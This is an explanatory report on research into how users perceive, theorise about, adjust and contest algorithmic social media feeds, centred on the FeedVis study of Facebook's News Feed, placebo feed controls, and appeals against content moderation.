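Two to six months later, the researchers emailed participants two questions about whether the study had changed their satisfaction with the News Feed or how they used Facebook. (Matias's account dates the lab sessions to April to November 2013 and the follow-up to June 2014, a gap of six to 14 months.) Thirty people replied. Eslami and colleagues say 83 percent of them reported changes in behaviour, which would be 25 people, but they also mention nine who reported no change, which leaves 21, or 70 percent.

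Those 21 had begun trying to influence what they saw. Many switched to the "Most Recent" setting, which sorted posts by time. Ten changed how they interacted with friends, for example by liking posts more selectively or visiting a friend's page so that the friend would show up again. Three people used Facebook less, including a woman who left because she felt the company had lied to her.

The behavioural results are weak evidence because they rely on what people said they did, and the study had no control group of users who had never seen FeedVis. The researchers also gave examples of changes in the question, such as liking more posts or using "Most Recent", and people then reported these among the changes they had made.

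Of the 30 people who replied, 24 said they were as satisfied as before or more so, and six were less satisfied. Some felt better about their own posts because they no longer took a lack of response as a snub. Eslami and colleagues write in their discussion that knowledge of the algorithm increased satisfaction, but in their abstract they write more cautiously that satisfaction stayed similar for most people. The published figure cannot show an increase, because it combines people who were more satisfied with people who felt no different. Ten others never replied, and if all of them had become less satisfied, the 24 would be only 60 percent of the original 40.

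### Other measures of awareness

In the same year, Rader and Gray asked Facebook users whether they believed that their feeds showed every post their friends created. According to IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, 73 percent felt that some stories were hidden, but only 20 percent suggested that an algorithm might be responsible. The survey may therefore conflict less with the 62.5 percent than it first seems to.

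The two studies measured different things. People may feel that they miss posts without suspecting a filter, as many of the unaware participants in Illinois did. The direct question also suggested to participants that they might be missing posts, while the story about Sarah left them to think of it themselves. If awareness means knowing that the platform itself selects posts, the 37.5 percent in the FeedVis study should be compared with a figure somewhere between Rader and Gray's 20 and 73 percent. The 20 percent is probably too low, because some people who knew about the algorithm may not have thought to mention it.

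Question wording remained a problem in later work. The interviewer for MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017) avoided the words "algorithm" and "personalization" so as not to give students the answer. A 2018 Pew survey instead asked American Facebook users how well they understood why their feeds included some posts and not others. Fortune (2018) reported that 53 percent said they did not understand this well, and only 14 percent said they understood it very well. Because the question presupposed that feeds are selective, it could not measure how many people already knew this.

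Claimed awareness is now much higher, at least in Britain. In a report by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, 85 percent of internet users in 2024 said they knew that sites and apps use algorithms to tailor content, up from 81 percent in 2023 (*Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report*, 2025). Among people over 65, the figure was 78 percent. The comparison with Illinois is loose, since Ofcom surveyed a different country and asked about the internet in general.

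The 85 percent may also be too high, because it is easier to say yes to a question about algorithms than to work out what will happen to Sarah's post. The same Ofcom research suggests that people can overestimate their skill. In it, 82 percent of online adults felt confident about recognising advertising. But when shown a Google search with the top four results labelled "sponsored", only 51 percent of search engine users knew that those results were there solely because someone had paid.

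Still, most of the rise is probably real, and awareness no longer seems to depend on the active habits that went with it in 2013. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 61 percent of adult social media users posted, shared or commented in 2024. Since 85 percent of internet users claimed to know about algorithms, many people who only read must have heard of them. By late 2025 the share who posted, shared or commented had fallen to 49 percent, although Ofcom had changed its method. The 2026 release has no newer figure for awareness of algorithms.

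Some platforms now tell users that they select which posts to show. For *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American users about the notes that sites such as Instagram and LinkedIn attach to posts to explain why they were recommended.

People can know that a feed is ranked without noticing how the ranking influences them. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), a post's position strongly affected which posts people chose from Reddit's popular feed, yet they rarely gave position as a reason. Researchers have therefore moved on from asking whether people know about curation. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) describes recent work on how people engage with algorithms and why they struggle to make sense of them.

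The hope that awareness makes people more active also seems weaker than it did in 2015. Briefly's *Trapped by what they know* summarises a survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, which found that those who knew more about algorithms were less likely to correct misinformation or seek out different views on social media. The result is a correlation, and these actions differ from changing a feed setting, but it suggests that people who understand a system may also conclude that there is little point in resisting it.

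### Why nobody can simply run FeedVis again

At the Harvard talk in July 2014, Karahalios said that the team planned to release FeedVis to the public soon. In April, Facebook had announced a new version of its API that would give an application a friend's data only if the friend used the application too. It shut down the old version on 30 April 2015, a week after the conference in Seoul where the team presented the paper. During 2015 it also stopped ordinary applications from reading users' News Feeds. FeedVis needed friends' data for one of its columns and the News Feed for the other.

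There were good reasons to close the interface. FeedVis participants signed consent forms, but the application also collected posts from their friends, who had not. Another researcher's quiz application used the same access to friends' data to gather information for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

Judith Donath, an audience member at Harvard, thought outsiders could rebuild the "All Stories" column without the API. In principle, a program could visit each friend's page through a participant's browser. But Facebook's terms forbid automated collection without its permission, and the company could disable the researchers' accounts, as it did to researchers at New York University.

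Other researchers have used sock puppets. *Biases in the Facebook News Feed* (2018), a study of the Italian elections, used only a few because each needed a full Facebook registration. The related *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) found that the feed favoured publishers aligned with the pages an account had liked, and that the filtering was strongest at the top of the feed. These studies measure the filtering without using anyone's private data. But a sock puppet has no family or old friends, so it cannot show what people wrongly conclude when a friend disappears from the feed.

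Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers might ask Facebook for records of what it showed users and what it held back. They would have to justify access to private posts and decide what belongs in "All Stories". In 2013, FeedVis could define that as everything on the pages of a participant's friends. Facebook now also recommends posts from accounts that users have never followed, so the posts it chooses from are no longer limited to those pages. A new study could still compare friends' posts with those that reached the feed, but it would cover only part of what Facebook selects.

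## How users explain, adjust and contest automated decisions

Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues used FeedVis to show 40 people what Facebook had hidden, and also asked them how they thought Facebook chose what to hide. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016) sorts the answers into ten folk theories, which are users' informal explanations of how a system works.

### Ten theories of one feed

According to the personal engagement theory, the more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see. The paper's title comes from a participant who liked posts and then hid them to avoid hearing more about the same subject. In the global popularity theory, a post reaches more people as it gets more likes and comments. In the control panel theory, Facebook follows the choices people make in its settings and menus. One participant thought that hiding horoscopes had kept them from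 reappearing.

The researchers named the Eye of Providence theory after the all-seeing eye because the people who held it thought Facebook was "powerful, perceptive, and ultimately unknowable". One man took the "very liberal posts" he saw from friends as a sign that Facebook could detect his own political leanings.

The other six were the format theory (plain text reaches more people than photos or video), the Narcissus theory (people see more from friends who resemble them), the original content theory (a new photo reaches more people than a shared one), the theory of loud and quiet friends (Facebook limits posts from people who post constantly), the fresh blood theory (Facebook favors posts from new friends) and the randomness theory.

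These theories can be useful even when they are wrong. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* describes the team's comparison with Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home thermostats. Some people in that study thought a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is roughly correct. Others thought it works like a tap, releasing more heat the further they turn it. Turning the dial to maximum does not warm a room faster, but in some cases people with this wrong theory used less energy than those with the better one.

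The theories helped less when the researchers asked participants to plan a change to their own feeds. Participants used only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel, and eight of the 40 could not think of a way to make the change. One woman who could not say how she would get her cousin's story to appear said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

The choice of those two theories makes sense, because they are the ones in which a user's own clicks plainly matter. One user can't make a post popular alone, and the randomness theory leaves nothing to adjust. But changes made through the control panel did not always last. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) recall in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* that participants who had sorted their feeds by time did not know that Facebook later switched them back to "Top Stories".

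The team called the hints that FeedVis gave "seams", meaning signs in an interface that reveal part of an automated process. Most software hides such signs so that using it feels effortless. Participants who saw the seams quickly developed theories about how the feed worked, including people who had been unaware of the algorithm an hour earlier. But the researchers could not check these theories against Facebook's algorithm, and FeedVis showed which posts were missing but not why. The study is therefore good evidence that seams prompt people to think about how a feed works, but it provides little evidence about whether their conclusions are correct.

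### Which algorithms people can predict

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) later measured directly how accurately people predict an algorithm's rankings. They assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 ranking algorithms and showed them a feed of political posts in that algorithm's order, with no explanation. Participants then predicted which post in each pair of new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task on which guessing would score about 50 percent.

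The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that people would succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. It had to use an idea that readily comes to mind ("available"), the idea had to be a single concept ("compact"), and the algorithm had to apply it much as the person would ("aligned"). Suppose a feed ranks posts by how rude they are. Rudeness is a single concept that most people would think of, but they would still predict badly if the algorithm counted every swear word as rude and they did not. A feed that added together scores for rudeness, length and local interest would not be compact.

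As predicted, accuracy was highest for algorithms that met all three conditions and close to chance for those that failed even one. Complexity mattered less than one might expect, since people could predict some rankings made by large language models but failed to predict some based only on word counts.

Popowski and colleagues describe the usual social media feed as a mixture of likes, shares, comments, viewing time and the age of a post, and no everyday idea covers that mixture. This makes it harder for people to learn how a feed works by watching it. Several of the ten folk theories may each have identified one factor. If so, more seams like those in FeedVis would have given people more examples without showing them how the factors are combined.

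The experiment is a limited test of seams. Its participants saw a ranking briefly and could not experiment with it, whereas Facebook users can like a friend's posts for a week and see what happens. The participants also had an easier task than those in the FeedVis study, since predicting which post will come first is simpler than working out how to move a post. Nobody explained the algorithms to them, so the result is not evidence against explaining algorithms in words.

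In her dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems*, written under Karahalios's supervision, Motahhare Eslami compared the effects of giving people different amounts of information about how an algorithm filtered online reviews (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019). More information helped people understand a decision but did not change whether they agreed with it. In *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms*, Eslami and Karahalios (2019) argued for interfaces that give users an overall understanding of an algorithm without promising certainty. This aim is more modest than teaching people how a feed works, and it fits the later evidence better.

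### Finding the settings

Users who can turn off an automated feature don't need a theory of how it works. In October 2015, Karahalios said of Facebook's feed controls, "While the levers exist, people don't use them because they're hidden." The quote is from a Huffington Post story excerpted in Grainger College of Engineering's *Uncovering online algorithms* (2015).

The 2020 study by Hsu and colleagues, with Karahalios as last author, tested this in two ways. The researchers first asked 75 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed. Eleven were invented. On average people got 23 right, one fewer than if they had answered "it exists" every time. On a measure that gives no credit for that strategy, 51 percent did no better than chance. People who had held a job that involved Facebook were more confident than the rest but no more accurate. In the FeedVis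 study, everyone who managed a page had known about the filter, so people seem to learn from such experience that a system exists but not how to control it.

In the second part, 36 people from the Champaign-Urbana and St. Louis areas logged in to their own accounts and looked for six settings, with one to three minutes for each. Everyone whose session the researchers could analyse took at least one wrong path. Some looked for birthday notifications under "Events", reasoning that birthdays are events. At the time, Facebook was introducing a new notifications page that put the control for message sounds under "Browser". People with the new page took an average of 73 seconds to complete the message-sound task, compared with 34 seconds for people with the old one. When asked to find the setting that permanently deletes an account, ten people picked the one that only deactivates it, and eight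 of them thought they had succeeded.

A researcher then took the participants through each of Facebook's feed settings and asked whether they wanted to change it. Of the 35 who finished, 33 (94 percent) changed at least one. The figure supports Karahalios's remark about hidden levers, though people may change more settings when someone sits beside them and asks. Many misunderstood what they were changing. Eight wrongly thought that their choices in the advertising settings would reduce the number of ads.

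Newer research on privacy settings suggests that the problem persists. Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 541 people about six social media platforms. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Click here for confusion*, many did not know about common privacy settings, and many, especially older users, had trouble finding them. Participants found TikTok's privacy controls easy to locate, so the difficulty is avoidable.

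### Controls that do nothing

People who find a setting may still not be able to tell whether it works. Platforms rarely document what a button such as "Not interested" does, and its effects may be slow or too small to notice.

Kristen Vaccaro, then Karahalios's doctoral student, led a study of how people respond when such a control doesn't work. For *The illusion of control* (2018), the team built a Twitter feed viewer with a slider marked "Popularity". The slider filtered tweets by popularity in one version and shuffled them at random in another. People liked the feed more when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the tweets did not match the setting, people explained the mismatch away or blamed themselves for not understanding the system.

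Karahalios, Vaccaro and Sandvig later helped re-examine the finding, and most of the effect disappeared. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, analysed data from 762 people in a probability sample of American adults. Each person browsed one of five randomly assigned versions of a Twitter feed for 60 seconds: a feed in time order with no control, a shuffled feed with no control, or a feed with a working slider, a sham slider, or a button that swapped the first two threads.

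The five versions let the team test explanations that the first study had not separated. The main experiment favoured the explanation that people who expect a slider to improve the feed use it, feel in control and rate the feed more highly. It did not support three other explanations. If people simply enjoy clicking, the swap button should have pleased them. If they enjoy variety, the shuffled feed should have pleased them. If they like having a control available, a slider should have pleased even those who never used it.

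The effect was small. The largest difference between any two of the five groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Only about 30 percent of the people who had a slider used it, and even if the whole gain went to them, it would be only about 0.4 points each. Follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users, who saw their own feeds and used the sliders about twice as often, also found little difference.

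The evidence for the fourth explanation is weaker than the evidence on size. The researchers assigned the sliders at random, but participants decided whether to use them, and people who try a slider may be easier to please. The researchers adjusted for some differences between those who used the sliders and those who didn't, including familiarity with social media, but could not rule out others.

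Hsu and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap between the two studies. The 2018 viewer showed ten tweets at a time, and people could see more only by moving the slider, so even a random slider was useful. In the newer version they could scroll. If Hsu and colleagues are right, part of the original "placebo" effect came from being able to see more tweets. Research outside social media also suggests the effect is small. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it really improved their chances.

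### Can a sense of control mislead?

People can seriously misunderstand a control even when the effect on their satisfaction is small. Someone who wrongly believes that a privacy setting has stopped Facebook from tracking them has no reason to look for one that does. People who blame themselves when a control fails will not complain, so the company does not hear about the problem from them.

Some designers defend placebo controls. According to a news release from the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering, Vaccaro has compared them to the "Close Door" button in a lift. In *Your World is Full of Placebo Buttons (and That's a Good Thing)*, Nir Eyal argues that such buttons help people comfort themselves, and that people use products partly for how those products make them feel.

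A more careful version of this defence relies on what the user would want. Researchers call a trick "benevolent deception" if its target would endorse it. Hsu and colleagues imagine a person with an eating disorder who keeps asking for more dieting videos. A platform might pretend to accept the request but ignore it, on the grounds that the person would approve of this to protect their health.

Hsu and colleagues accept that such cases may exist but think they are rare. People use feeds to follow friends, read the news, learn things and pass the time, so a company cannot easily know which deception they would all welcome. Someone who reads news through a false popularity filter may draw wrong conclusions about what other people think. A company also risks being found out. Facebook once let users limit their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with apps those friends used, and the resulting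 lawsuit ended in a $5 billion settlement.

The 2025 result further weakens the designers' case. They weigh a gain in comfort against a loss of honesty, and the gain now looks close to zero, at least for a slider on a feed. This objection doesn't apply to the eating disorder example, where the benefit is the person's health. But the platform could achieve the same end by telling the person that it limits such videos.

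### Feeds that users describe in words

Language models have also made it possible for people to control a feed by saying what they want to see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Teachable agents for end user empowerment in personalized feed curation* proposes software agents that users would teach to choose posts for them. The proposal starts from folk theories about how feeds work. People already try to train their feeds by strategically liking and hiding posts, and the proposal would let them teach an agent directly.

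Bonsai, a research system from 2025, lets users of the social network Bluesky describe a feed in ordinary language. The system turns the description into a plan for finding, filtering and ranking posts, and users can inspect and edit the plan. In a trial lasting several weeks, 15 people used it to find new material and remove unwanted posts. They also found that building a feed took more effort than they were used to.

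Instagram, which has far more users, introduced a simpler tool called "Your Algorithm" in December 2025. It lists the topics the company thinks a user wants to see in short videos and lets the user ask for more or less of each.

Both tools begin with ideas that users already have, so they should do well on two of Popowski and colleagues' three conditions. The remaining difficulty is alignment, since a system may select different posts for "uplifting science news" than its user would. Bonsai lets people inspect and correct the steps. Instagram's users can see the list of topics but not how much weight the company gives it, so they are in much the same position as someone moving a slider in 2018. Neither tool helps a person whose own post a platform has removed.

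### Appeals and contestability

An appeal is the usual remedy for a user whose content is removed or whose account is suspended. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on how people experience these decisions. They compared several appeal designs with a version that allowed no appeal, and measured whether people saw the decision as fair, the system as accountable and trustworthy, and themselves as having some control.

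None of the appeal designs did better than having no appeal at all, which surprised the team. The appeals people wrote help explain why. Many went beyond the individual decision and objected to the system's inconsistency, to automation, or to moderation itself, and a form that can only reverse one decision cannot resolve those complaints.

The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show that appeals are useless. An appeal that restores a wrongly deleted account is useful even if the owner still distrusts the company. But many people do not get their accounts back. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost accounts and describes severe barriers to recovering them, particularly for transgender users and sex workers.

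Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, show that an appeal can correct one decision without fixing the system that made it. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated systems repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the systems went on suspending others. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press.

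Contestability is the degree to which people can question an automated decision and get it changed. Vaccaro and colleagues use the term for a feature built into the system that also lets people influence how it makes later decisions. With such a feature, the first few complaints about Native American names would have led Facebook to re-examine the rule.

Most earlier work on contestability had involved experts, such as lawyers who correct software that sorts documents. Vaccaro, Karahalios and their colleagues instead held nine online workshops in June 2020 with 33 people from three groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Each workshop began with a real case. In one case, a mother had posted about a racist attack on her sons, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes because it repeated the attacker's words.

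The participants wanted people like themselves represented in the process, better communication from platforms, and more compassion in how platforms treated users. Nobody built or tested the designs that came out of the workshops. The proposals also don't settle what happens if groups that win a say over the rules want different rules. Vaccaro's (2020) dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, which Karahalios supervised, covers the placebo settings, the appeals and the workshops. Vaccaro concludes that ordinary users would need substantial support to contest decisions, and that platforms did not provide it at the time.

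Karahalios continued this line of work in 2025, giving a seminar at Stanford on audits and autonomy in April and commenting on human agency in Fast Company. On joining the MIT Media Lab, she said that audits are "a first step". Her remark applies to the real-name policy. An audit could have shown that Facebook was suspending Native Americans at a higher rate, but it would not have given them any way to change the rule. Karahalios does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk from AI.
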